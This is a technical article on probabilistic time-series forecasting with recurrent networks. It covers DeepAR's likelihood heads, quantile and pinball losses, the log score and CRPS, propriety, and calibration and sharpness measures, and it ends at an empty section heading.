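# Probabilistic time-series forecasting with recurrent networks: parametric likelihoods, quantile losses and the CRPS

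## Recurrent forecasters, scoring rules, calibration and sharpness

Probabilistic time-series forecasting predicts a probability distribution, rather than just a single number, for the future values of a quantity recorded at regular intervals. To decide how many umbrellas to stock, a shopkeeper who expects to sell 40 next week also needs to know how likely customers are to want 70. Since the late 2010s, many forecasters have used recurrent neural networks to predict these distributions. A recurrent network reads a series one value at a time and keeps a running summary, called the hidden state. Its last layers, called the output head, turn that summary into a distribution. Researchers disagree about what form the distribution should take and which loss should train the network. Both disagreements depend on how to score a whole distribution against the single value that is later observed.

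### One network for many series

Classical methods fit a separate model to each series. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) instead trains a single network on all the series together, so a forecast for an item with little history can draw on patterns the network learned from similar items. The method is meant for companies that hold thousands or millions of related series, such as the electricity use of individual households, the load on each server in a data centre, or the sales of every product in a retailer's catalogue. The largest dataset in the paper contained the weekly sales of 534,884 items at Amazon, and the task was to forecast the next 52 weeks of each.

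Write $y_{i,t}$ for the value of series $i$ at time $t$, $T$ for the last time with a known value, and $H$ for the horizon, the number of future steps to forecast. Write $x_{i,t}$ for the covariates, side information that the forecaster knows in advance, such as the day of the week or a planned promotion. The target is the conditional distribution

$$P\left(y_{i,T+1},\dots,y_{i,T+H}\mid y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,T},\;x_{i,1},\dots,x_{i,T+H}\right).$$

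The network handles the conditioning through the hidden state, a vector that starts at zero and changes at each step by the rule

$$h_{i,t}=h\left(h_{i,t-1},\,y_{i,t-1},\,x_{i,t};\,\Theta\right).$$

The weights $\Theta$ are the same for every series and every time step. Salinas and colleagues built the function $h$ from three layers of LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, recurrent units with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. The network compresses the history, whatever its length, into a vector of fixed size, and the forecast depends on past values only through that vector.

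The output head then maps $h_{i,t}$ to a predictive distribution for $y_{i,t}$. A simple head outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. Beyond time $T$ there is no observed value to feed into the next update, so an autoregressive forecaster draws a value from the predictive distribution at each step and feeds it back. These draws form a sample path. Other designs have the head predict all $H$ steps at once.

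A forecaster can keep the same recurrent part while its head changes. In *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks*, Gouttes, Rasul and colleagues (2021) compared several heads on one recurrent architecture with the same training settings. One can therefore study the choice of head and loss separately from how best to summarise the past.

### Quantiles and the pinball loss

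A predictive distribution for a single number can take several equivalent forms. The density $f$ gives the relative likelihood of each value. The distribution function $F(x)$ gives the probability that the outcome is at most $x$. The quantile function runs the other way, from a probability level $\alpha$ to a value:

$$Q(\alpha)=\inf\{x:\alpha\le F(x)\}.$$

When $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing, $Q$ is simply its inverse. For a standard normal distribution $Q(0.5)=0$ and $Q(0.9)\approx1.28$.

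A forecaster who wants only one quantile can train for it directly with the pinball loss. For an outcome $y$ and a forecast $q$ of the $\alpha$-quantile, the loss is

$$L_\alpha(y,q)=\alpha\,(y-q)_+ +(1-\alpha)\,(q-y)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With $\alpha=0.9$ and a forecast of 100, an outcome of 110 costs 9 and an outcome of 90 costs 1. The asymmetry pushes the best forecast upwards until outcomes exceed it only one time in ten.

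To see why it stops there, raise $q$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. With probability $F(q)$ the outcome lies below the forecast and the loss grows by $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. With probability $1-F(q)$ the outcome lies above it and the loss shrinks by $\alpha\varepsilon$. The expected change is

$$\varepsilon\left[(1-\alpha)F(q)-\alpha(1-F(q))\right]=\varepsilon\left[F(q)-\alpha\right].$$

Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected loss as long as $F(q)<\alpha$ and increases it once $F(q)>\alpha$, so the expected loss is smallest at the $\alpha$-quantile. At $\alpha=0.5$ the pinball loss is half the absolute error, and the minimiser is the median. The pinball loss can also represent costs in inventory planning. If a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit, the stock level with the lowest expected cost is the 0.9-quantile of demand.

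The true quantile also minimises the expected value of losses other than the pinball loss. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved that one can first apply any nondecreasing function to both the forecast and the outcome, and the true quantile will still minimise the expected loss. Someone forecasting positive sales, for instance, could take logarithms first and estimate the same quantile while weighting errors differently.

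### The log score

For a full distribution the oldest score in common use is the log score,

$$\mathrm{LogS}(f,y)=-\log f(y).$$

The log score summed over the training data is the negative log-likelihood, so maximum likelihood training minimizes the log score. The score depends only on the forecast density at the observed value $y$, so two forecasts with the same density at $y$ get the same score, even if one puts the rest of its probability close to $y$ and the other puts it far away. Gneiting and Raftery report a 1979 theorem of Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only score with this property that encourages honest forecasts.

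Scoring a continuous density with the log score causes problems when the data take only certain values. In a 2005 forecasting contest, entrants who used continuous densities for discrete outcomes could improve their log scores by placing tall, artificial spikes on the possible values. Forecasts that assign probabilities to the discrete values, such as a distribution over whole-number sales, avoid this problem. Daily rainfall, which is often exactly zero and otherwise continuous, needs both a probability at zero and a density over positive amounts.

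### Three formulas for the CRPS

The continuous ranked probability score works on the distribution function and so avoids the difficulty. It goes back to Matheson and Winkler in 1976, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a review of the field. In its original form it is the squared distance between the forecast's distribution function and that of a perfect forecast, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

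$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\right)^2dx.$$

At each threshold $x$, the integrand is the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, which meteorologists call the Brier score. The CRPS integrates this score over all thresholds.

The same number is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels, a form that Gouttes and colleagues use to train a network:

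$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1L_\alpha\left(y,Q(\alpha)\right)d\alpha.$$

The two formulas agree at each point $x$. When the quantile $Q(\alpha)$ lies above $y$, its pinball loss is $1-\alpha$ times the distance from $y$ to $Q(\alpha)$, so each point between them contributes $1-\alpha$. A point $x$ above $y$ lies between them for the levels greater than $F(x)$, and its total over those levels is $2\int_{F(x)}^1(1-\alpha)\,d\alpha=(1-F(x))^2$, which is the integrand of the original formula above the outcome. Below the outcome, the same argument gives $2\int_0^{F(x)}\alpha\,d\alpha=F(x)^2$.

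Gneiting and Raftery drew attention to another expression, which involves neither a distribution function nor a quantile function:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb E|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second gives credit for the spread that the forecast admitted to. If the forecast is a single number the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error. It comes in the units of the data, and it lets one compare a point forecast with a distribution on the same scale. The energy score extends this formula from single numbers to vectors.

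The expression suits a network that can only produce samples. Given $M$ equally likely draws $x_1,\dots,x_M$, Frion, Drumetz and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting*, compute

$$\frac1M\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac1{2M^2}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|.$$

They note that this formula is increasingly used as a training loss, especially in data-driven models of the atmosphere. With few draws, it slightly overestimates the CRPS because the $M$ pairs that match a draw with itself add nothing to the spread term. For 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the overestimate averages about 0.006, compared with a typical score of 0.56.

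### Propriety

A score is useful for training and for ranking only if a forecaster cannot improve it by misreporting. Gneiting and Raftery made this requirement precise. Suppose the outcome really has distribution $G$. A score $S$, read as a loss, is proper if

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\,S(G,Y)\le\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\,S(F,Y)\quad\text{for every forecast }F,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only for $F=G$. Their own paper treats scores as rewards and has the inequality the other way round; most later work minimises, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* observes. The log score is strictly proper, and so is the CRPS among distributions with a finite mean absolute value. They differ in how much a wrong forecast costs on average. Under the log score the expected excess over the true distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of the true density to the forecast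 density. Under the CRPS it is $\int(F(x)-G(x))^2dx$.

Some plausible scores are improper, meaning that a forecaster can expect to do better by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. One example is the density at the outcome, without the logarithm. Under this score, a forecaster who believes in a standard normal distribution can expect to do better by reporting a narrow uniform distribution around zero. Another example is a variant of the CRPS that replaces the pinball loss with the squared distance between quantile and outcome, averaged over all quantile levels. The best report is then a single point at the mean.

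Gneiting and Raftery tested the practical effect of the choice of scoring rule on 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead with an ensemble of five weather-model runs. The ensemble was overconfident, since its mean had a root-mean-square error of 3.30 millibars but its members had a typical spread of only 2.13. They centred a normal distribution on the ensemble mean, set its standard deviation to $r$ times the ensemble's, and found the $r$ that gave the best value of each score. Four proper scores were best with a wider forecast than the ensemble's, with $r$ at 1.62 for the CRPS and 2.41 for the log score. Two improper scores were best at 0.05 and 0.02, which would have narrowed the already overconfident forecast almost to a point.

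Propriety also justifies using these scores as training losses. If a parametric family contains the true distribution, then under standard conditions, minimising the average of a strictly proper score leads to the true parameters as the data grow. This applies to both maximum likelihood and CRPS minimisation, so with a correct family and plenty of data, they lead to the same parameters.

On individual outcomes they can behave quite differently. Take two normal forecasts with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 2, and score them against outcomes of 0 and 3. For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, put $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$. Then

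$$\mathrm{LogS}=\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\log\sigma+\tfrac12z^2,$$

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac1{\sqrt\pi}\right],$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the distribution function of the standard normal.

| Forecast | Log score at 0 | Log score at 3 | CRPS at 0 | CRPS at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.92 | 5.42 | 0.23 | 2.44 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 1.61 | 2.74 | 0.47 | 1.99 |

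The narrow forecast scores better on both rules when the outcome is 0, and the wide one scores better when it is 3. On the log score, the narrow forecast is better by 0.69 at 0 and worse by 2.68 at 3, almost four times as much. On the CRPS, it is better by 0.23 and worse by 0.45, a ratio of about two. The log score contains a $z^2$ term, while the CRPS grows only about linearly as the outcome moves far from the forecast. This difference affects what a network learns when its distribution family is wrong.

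If the outcomes come from the narrow distribution, the narrow forecast has the lower expected score under both rules, which is consistent with propriety. The expected log score is 1.42 for the narrow forecast and 1.74 for the wide one, and the expected CRPS is 0.56 for the narrow forecast and 0.66 for the wide one.

### Calibration and sharpness

An average score does not show what is wrong with a forecast. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) separated two qualities. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, outcomes should fall below the 0.9-quantile 90% of the time. Sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions, which depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting et al. proposed that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

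Their simulation shows why calibration alone is too weak a goal. At each of 10,000 steps, it drew a number $\mu_t$ from a standard normal distribution and then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew $\mu_t$ and forecast the correct distribution. A climatological forecaster always forecast the long-run distribution of outcomes, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. An "unfocused" forecaster averaged the correct distribution with a copy of it shifted by one unit, up or down at random. A fourth, named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, picked at random among three faulty forecasts: one half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one with the right centre but too much spread.

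| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% interval | Width of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Width of 90% interval | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 1.35 | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 1.49 | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 1.52 | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 1.91 | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters look equally good by coverage. The usual graphical check is a histogram of $F_t(y_t)$, the level at which each outcome fell in its own forecast. It should be flat for a calibrated forecaster, and all four histograms were essentially flat. The forecasters do differ in their widths, and both proper scores rank them in the same order as the widths.

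Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecaster is the ideal one, but they also constructed a pair of forecasts that had the right coverage at every level and a smaller total variance than the true distributions. Because coverage is averaged over many occasions, a forecaster whose intervals are too narrow on some days and too wide on others can pass the check. Greater sharpness at equal coverage is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, of a better forecast.

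### Measures in forecasting studies

Coverage is the simplest measure of calibration: the share of outcomes that fall below a given quantile, or inside a given interval. Salinas and colleagues plot it against the stated level, so that perfect calibration appears as a diagonal line. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, condense the plot into the probabilistic calibration error,

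$$\mathrm{PCE}=\frac1{|A|}\sum_{\alpha\in A}\left|\alpha-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbf 1\{y_t\le\hat q_t^{\,\alpha}\}\right|,$$

where $\hat q_t^{\,\alpha}$ is the forecast quantile at time $t$ and $A$ contains the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The PCE is 0 at best and reaches 0.5 when every outcome lies on the same side of all the quantiles. Adler and colleagues loosely treat values below 0.05 as good and values above 0.15 as much worse. Small samples inflate it: over 24 independent outcomes, even a perfect forecaster is off by about 0.08 on average at the median level.

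The PCE has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. To do that, Adler and colleagues subtract the observed coverage of central intervals from the stated coverage and average the differences, which gives a positive number when too few outcomes fall inside the intervals. They measure sharpness by interval width, which does not show whether the interval is in the right place. They compute the width as the distance between two forecast quantiles, such as the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles, divided by the distance between the same quantiles of the data.

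The interval score combines width with misses. For a central interval $[l,u]$ with stated coverage $1-a$,

$$\mathrm{IS}_a=(u-l)+\frac2a(l-y)_+ +\frac2a(y-u)_+.$$

For a 95% interval, the factor $2/a$ is 40, so an outcome one unit outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 units of extra width. The interval score equals $2/a$ times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, which makes it proper. The mean scaled interval score (MSIS) averages the interval score over the horizon and divides by the average error of a naive forecast that repeats earlier values, so that series on different scales can be compared.

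Gneiting and Raftery gave an example in which the interval score identifies the better forecast but coverage and average width do not. They simulated 100,000 steps of a series whose volatility depends on its current value and compared several 95% intervals. The interval from the true conditional distribution covered 95.01% of outcomes with an average width of 4.00. Another interval, designed to be as narrow as possible on average while keeping its coverage, covered 94.98% with an average width of 3.79. It was narrower on average because it collapsed to a single point when the variance was highest, which is when a user most needs an interval. Its average interval score was 10.64, worse than the true interval's 9.55.

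For quantiles the usual summary is the normalised quantile loss. At level $\alpha$, over all series and steps,

$$\frac{2\sum_{i,t}L_\alpha(y_{i,t},\hat q_{i,t}^{\,\alpha})}{\sum_{i,t}|y_{i,t}|}.$$

Salinas and colleagues call this normalized quantile loss the $\rho$-risk, where $\rho$ is the quantile level, and also apply it to totals over several time steps. At the median, it is the total absolute error divided by the total volume. Averaging it over a grid of levels gives the weighted quantile loss, which approximates the CRPS divided by the mean absolute value of the data. Large series still dominate the score after division by the grand total, so an item that sells thousands of units a week can outweigh hundreds of slow sellers.

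The CRPS, the weighted quantile loss and the MSIS all mix calibration with sharpness, as Adler and colleagues stress, citing an earlier proof by Chung and colleagues. A model can have a lower CRPS than another because its median is closer to the truth, even though its intervals are less well calibrated. Coverage and the PCE measure only calibration, and the climatological forecaster shows that a calibrated forecast can still be of little use. A comparison of output heads that reports only one kind of measure therefore doesn't show where an advantage came from.

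### Three kinds of output head

Output heads differ in how they describe the forecast distribution, and the loss mostly follows from that. A head can output the parameters of a distribution the modeller chose beforehand, as in DeepAR, and training then minimises the log score. It can output the quantiles at fixed levels, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and training minimises the sum of their pinball losses. Or it can represent the whole quantile function, and training minimises the CRPS. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* (Gasthaus, Benidis and colleagues, 2019) does this with a spline whose shape the network sets.

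## The case for a parametric likelihood: DeepAR

With DeepAR, the modeller chooses a family of distributions, such as the normal or the negative binomial, before training, and the network outputs that family's parameters at every time step. Salinas and colleagues designed it at Amazon, where many of the series are counts of items sold. A few items sell in huge numbers and most hardly sell. Much of the design deals with that spread.

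### Inputs and the hidden state

DeepAR feeds covariates into each update of the hidden state, including the age of the series and calendar information, such as the hour and weekday for hourly data or the week of the year for weekly data. Each series also has a category, and the network learns a vector, called an embedding, for each category. In the retail data the category is a broad product group, so forecasts for an item with no sales history can still draw on what the network has learned about similar products.

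The LSTM cells carry out the update. Leave out the series index, and let $u_t$ be the vector that joins $y_{t-1}$, $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. A cell computes three gates, each with entries between 0 and 1,

$$f_t=s(W_fu_t+b_f),\quad g_t=s(W_gu_t+b_g),\quad o_t=s(W_ou_t+b_o),$$

where $s$ is the logistic function, and then updates an internal memory $c_t$ and an output $h_t$:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+g_t\odot\tanh(W_cu_t+b_c),\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

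The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of vectors. Where $f_t$ is close to 1 and $g_t$ is close to 0, the memory passes to the next step almost unchanged, so information can persist for many steps. Each higher layer takes the output of the layer below as its input, and the output head uses the top layer's output.

Even so, the network would have to retain a yearly pattern in daily data through 365 updates of its hidden state. The version of DeepAR in SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for machine learning, therefore also takes older values directly as inputs. For daily series, AWS's *DeepAR Hyperparameters* lists the values from one, two, three and four weeks earlier and from a year earlier.

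DeepAR uses the encoder-decoder layout of machine translation, in which an encoder network processes a sentence and a decoder network generates the translation. In DeepAR, the encoder processes the known past and the decoder produces the forecast. A translation model needs separate weights for the two languages, but the past and future of a sales series are the same kind of data, so DeepAR's encoder and decoder share one set of weights. The encoder's last hidden state becomes the decoder's initial hidden state.

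The head turns $h_{i,t}$ into parameters $\theta(h_{i,t})$ of the chosen density or probability function $\ell$, and the forecast for the whole horizon is a product:

$$\prod_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\ell\left(y_{i,t}\mid\theta(h_{i,t})\right).$$

The product does not make the time steps independent, because $h_{i,t}$ depends on $y_{i,t-1}$ and, through the earlier states, on every value before it.

### The Gaussian and negative binomial heads

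For real-valued data, Salinas and colleagues use a normal distribution,

$$\ell(y\mid\mu,\sigma)=\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

$$\mu=w_\mu^\top h+b_\mu,\qquad\sigma=\log\left(1+\exp(w_\sigma^\top h+b_\sigma)\right).$$

The mean is a linear function of the hidden state. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, keeps the standard deviation positive. Both parameters change from step to step, so the forecast can widen before a holiday and narrow afterwards.

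For counts they use the negative binomial distribution, with mean $\mu$ and a shape parameter $\alpha$:

$$\ell(y\mid\mu,\alpha)=\frac{\Gamma(y+\frac1\alpha)}{\Gamma(y+1)\,\Gamma(\frac1\alpha)}\left(\frac1{1+\alpha\mu}\right)^{1/\alpha}\left(\frac{\alpha\mu}{1+\alpha\mu}\right)^{y},\qquad y=0,1,2,\dots$$

Softplus keeps both parameters positive. The variance is $\mu+\alpha\mu^2$, so as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the distribution approaches the Poisson, the standard model for independent events, whose variance equals its mean. The variance of sales is usually larger than the mean because customers buy in batches and demand rises and falls for reasons outside the data. The parameter $\alpha$ measures this excess variance.

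For an item with mean weekly sales of 2 and $\alpha=1$, the negative binomial has variance 6 and gives probability 1/3 to a week without a sale. A Poisson distribution with the same mean gives 0.14. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts about 21% of its probability on negative sales.

The head also works with other distribution families, as long as we can sample from them quickly and compute the log-likelihood and its gradient. For example, a beta distribution suits proportions, and a Bernoulli distribution suits binary series.

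### Training on windows

Training maximises the summed log-likelihood,

$$\mathcal L(\Theta)=\sum_i\sum_t\log\ell\left(y_{i,t}\mid\theta(h_{i,t})\right),$$

which is the same as minimising the log score. The training data supply every input to the network, so each hidden state is a fixed function of known numbers and gradient descent can work on the sum directly. A classical state-space model has to average over states that nobody observed. The convenience has a price at forecast time, when the network must run on its own samples instead of real values.

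Salinas and colleagues train the network on many overlapping windows of fixed length cut from each series, for example a year of weekly history followed by a year to predict. The part to predict must contain real values, but the history may begin before the item existed, with zeros in place of the missing values. Windows like these train the network to forecast new products. Because the encoder and decoder are the same network, the training objective can also include the likelihood of the values in the history.

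Windows that start at different dates also prevent the network from using position in the window as a stand-in for the date, so it can learn the effect of Christmas only from the calendar covariates.

### Series of very different sizes

On logarithmic axes, the number of Amazon items plotted against their sales falls roughly along a straight line, which is characteristic of a power law. A network given raw sales would have to handle inputs from 1 to many thousands and produce outputs over the same range. This is difficult because its $\tanh$ units flatten out for large inputs.

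DeepAR gives each series a scale factor, one plus its mean over the $T_0$ steps of the history part of the window:

$$\nu_i=1+\frac1{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}y_{i,t}.$$

The network receives $y_{i,t-1}/\nu_i$ as input, and the head multiplies the parameters back up. For a normal distribution, both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ grow by the factor $\nu_i$. One could get the same result by dividing the data before training, since this changes the log-likelihood only by a constant, $\log\nu_i$, at each step. Counts don't allow this shortcut, because a count divided by 37.4 is no longer a whole number and the negative binomial gives it no probability. So the likelihood stays on the original scale, and the head computes

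$$\mu=\nu_i\log(1+e^{o_\mu}),\qquad\alpha=\frac{\log(1+e^{o_\alpha})}{\sqrt{\nu_i}},$$

where $o_\mu$ and $o_\alpha$ are linear functions of the hidden state.

The square root gives large series less noise relative to their mean by default. If both softplus terms equal 1, a series with $\nu_i=4$ has a standard deviation of 87% of its mean, compared with 10% for a series with $\nu_i=10{,}000$. The network can still learn a different pattern where that fits the data better.

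Current software implements this scaling in different ways. AutoGluon is an Amazon library that selects and combines forecasting models. Its manual, *Forecasting Time Series*, describes a version of DeepAR that divides each window by its mean absolute value, which also works for series with negative values. *PyTorch Losses*, from the forecasting company Nixtla, describes splitting each scale-dependent parameter into a base scale and a multiplier that the network learns.

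Even with scaling, uniform random sampling of training windows rarely selects the few large series, so the model underfits them. Salinas and colleagues therefore pick windows with probability proportional to $\nu_i$. This effectively gives large series more weight in the likelihood, which suits the $\rho$-risk they use to evaluate the forecasts, since large series dominate that score too.

### Forecasting by repeated sampling

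To forecast, the network first runs through the known history and then generates sample paths from $T+1$ to $T+H$. Salinas and colleagues draw 200 paths and estimate each week's 0.9-quantile as the value that 90% of the paths fall below in that week.

With a normal likelihood, DeepAR assumes only that each value is normally distributed given the preceding ones. Marginal forecasts more than one step ahead can have other shapes. At $T+2$, each path has its own normal distribution, with a mean and standard deviation that depend on the value drawn at $T+1$. The marginal forecast is the average of these distributions, so it can be skewed or have heavy tails.

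Estimating extreme quantiles requires many sample paths. With 100 paths, only about five lie above the 0.95-quantile, and AWS advises customers to consider drawing more when they evaluate high quantiles.

### Accuracy on car parts and Amazon sales

The main accuracy tests use three datasets of sales counts. One contains monthly sales of 1,046 parts from a US car company. The other two contain weekly sales of Amazon items, one for all 534,884 items and one for a subset of 39,700. The baselines include exponential smoothing and Croston's method, a classical technique for items that sell only occasionally. The strongest earlier methods are a negative binomial autoregression by Ralph Snyder and colleagues on the car parts, and a state-space model by Matthias Seeger and colleagues on the Amazon data.

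Salinas and colleagues also trained two simpler recurrent networks, sampling windows uniformly for both. For the one with a Gaussian head, they divided each series by $\nu_i$ and multiplied the outputs by $\nu_i$. They used no scaling for the other, which had a negative binomial head.

The table gives the $\rho$-risk relative to the strongest earlier method, so values below 1 are improvements. Each figure averages the risks at the 0.5- and 0.9-quantiles over several forecast spans. On the Amazon data, the risks are computed on total sales over spans such as the first two weeks and the twelve weeks that begin three weeks ahead.

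| Method | Car parts | Amazon subset | Amazon full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian head, simple scaling, uniform sampling | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Negative binomial head, no scaling, uniform sampling | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.93 |
| DeepAR | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

(The paper's supplement prints the two weights of the pinball loss the wrong way round. Read literally, its formula would score the 0.1-quantile under the name of the 0.9-quantile.)

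DeepAR beats the earlier methods on all three datasets, by 6%, 23% and 15%. It beats the Gaussian network by even more, but that gap can't all be attributed to the choice of likelihood family, because the two networks also differ in scaling and sampling. The negative binomial network helps to separate these causes. On the Amazon subset, it did almost as badly as the Gaussian one, and the risk fell from 1.17 to 0.77 only when scaling and weighted sampling were added. On the car parts, it was already at 0.99 without any scaling, so the family seems to account for most of the gap there.

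The Gaussian network's losses on the car parts also fit that explanation. Its relative risk was 1.34 at the median but only 1.04 at the 0.9-quantile. Sales of slow-moving parts are skewed, with many zeros and an occasional large order, so their median lies below their mean, whereas the median and mean of a normal distribution are always equal.

Two further tests used hourly data on the electricity use of 370 customers and the occupancy of 963 freeway lanes around San Francisco. DeepAR's total absolute error, as a share of total volume, was 0.07 on electricity and 0.17 on traffic, compared with 0.16 and 0.20 for a matrix factorisation method. These figures concern point forecasts, so they are evidence for the recurrent network more than for its likelihood.

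Amazon tells customers in *Use the SageMaker AI DeepAR forecasting algorithm* that DeepAR outperforms the classical methods ARIMA and exponential smoothing on datasets with hundreds of related series. In *A Flexible Forecasting Stack*, however, Amazon researchers Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2024) class DeepAR as ready for production but find no dominant forecasting algorithm, and say that the best choice depends on the data.

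### Why choose a family

Advocates of a parametric likelihood argue first that modellers often know something about the data that the network would otherwise have to learn, and that choosing the family builds this knowledge into every forecast. The negative binomial, for example, restricts sales forecasts to non-negative whole numbers, and another family can keep an attendance rate between 0 and 1. This helps most for series with little history, where the shape of the distribution is hard to learn from the data alone.

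A parametric head also gives an explicit density, so we can compute the log score of each new observation and multiply the densities along an observed path to get its likelihood. We can also compute quantiles far into the tail, such as the stock that would suffice in 999 weeks out of 1,000, which we can't get from a head that outputs quantiles only up to level 0.9. That estimate depends heavily on the distribution family, though, because few training outcomes lie so far out.

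DeepAR can handle missing values easily because it models the series. When an item is out of stock for a week, its recorded sales are zero but demand is not, and a network trained on those zeros would learn to forecast too little. DeepAR can treat that week as missing by drawing a value from its own predictive distribution to feed into the next update and leaving the week out of the likelihood. Bohlke-Schneider, Kapoor and Januschowski (2020), in *Resilient Neural Forecasting Systems*, describe this mechanism in an Amazon staffing system, with an extra input that marks which values are missing. They warn against filling the gaps by hand and then scoring forecasts on the filled values, because this favours models that resemble the filling method.

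Finally, sample paths let a user estimate the distribution of any function of the future values. The user can forecast the total over the next eight weeks by summing each path over those weeks and taking quantiles of the sums. The fraction of paths on which stock runs out before the next delivery estimates the chance of that happening.

*On the Impact of Deep Learning-based Time-series Forecasts on Multistage Stochastic Programming* (Wang, Cevik and Bodur, 2020) tested paths in this role on lot sizing, where a firm decides how much of each product to make in each period before it knows demand. The study measured the gap between each policy's cost and the cost with perfect foresight on two demand datasets. With DeepAR's forecasts, this gap improved by an average of 16% compared with a first-order autoregression, in which each value depends only on the one before. The improvement was 20% for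 policies based on a set of sampled scenarios and 56% for those based on a predicted worst case. A first-order autoregression is a weak baseline, and any network that produces good paths might have done as well, so the study supports sampling more than any particular likelihood family.

### The cost of choosing a family

The main objection to a parametric likelihood is that the forecaster has to choose a distribution family and may choose the wrong one. Suppose 98% of outcomes come from a standard normal distribution and 2% from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Maximum likelihood fits a single normal with standard deviation 1.73, because the rare large values account for most of the variance. Its 90% interval runs from −2.84 to 2.84 and covers 98% of outcomes, whereas an interval from −1.73 to 1.73 would have covered 90%. Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic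 Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, describes the same problem in regression networks, where Gaussian heads often give overly wide intervals when the data contain outliers.

Defenders of parametric heads can answer with a more flexible family. The Student-t distribution adds a third parameter, the degrees of freedom $k$, which controls the weight of the tails:

$$\ell(y\mid\mu,\sigma,k)=\frac{\Gamma(\frac{k+1}2)}{\Gamma(\frac k2)\sqrt{k\pi}\,\sigma}\left(1+\frac1k\left(\frac{y-\mu}\sigma\right)^2\right)^{-(k+1)/2}.$$

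Here $\sigma$ is a scale, not the standard deviation. For large $k$ the distribution is almost normal. For small $k$ an outlier raises the log score far less. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, an outcome of 10 has a log score of 50.9 under the normal distribution and 8.1 under a Student-t with $k=3$. The network can therefore keep its intervals narrow for ordinary outcomes and still allow for rare extremes.

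But the Student-t is symmetric with a single peak, and like the normal, it gives probability to negative sales. When $k$ is 2 or less, its variance is infinite, and an autoregressive forecaster may then draw an enormous value and use it as an input for the rest of the path.

A mixture can take more varied shapes. With $K$ normal components, the head outputs

$$\ell(y)=\sum_{j=1}^K\pi_j\,\mathcal N(y\mid\mu_j,\sigma_j^2),$$

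where the weights $\pi_j$ are positive and add up to 1. Two components can describe a machine that will be either idle or running at full load in the next hour, a case where a single normal would put its peak at a load that never occurs. With enough components, a mixture can approximate almost any density.

The modeller then has to choose the number of components. The likelihood can also grow without limit, because one component can centre on an observed value with a standard deviation that shrinks towards zero while the other components still account for the rest of the data. Long runs of exact zeros make this more likely, so the modeller must set a minimum standard deviation or use a family that allows for zeros explicitly.

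One can try several likelihood families, with a separate training run for each, and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. That family is then used for every series in the collection, even if a catalogue contains both spare parts that sell twice a year and batteries that sell by the thousand.

A family that suits the data in theory can also forecast badly. A user of GluonTS, Amazon's open-source forecasting library, described forecasting 1,800 sales series in an online discussion titled *DeepAR very poor forecasts for weekly data*. A negative binomial head gave reasonable daily forecasts, with an error 0.66 times that of a naive forecast. When the user summed the daily sales into weekly totals, the ratio rose to 10. The user did not know why, and the dataset is private, so the family may not be the cause. Faulty code can produce similar results. Release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms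 list a fix in version 3.0.1 of NeuralForecast, Nixtla's open-source library, for poor performance with its negative binomial loss.

### Heads and losses in current software

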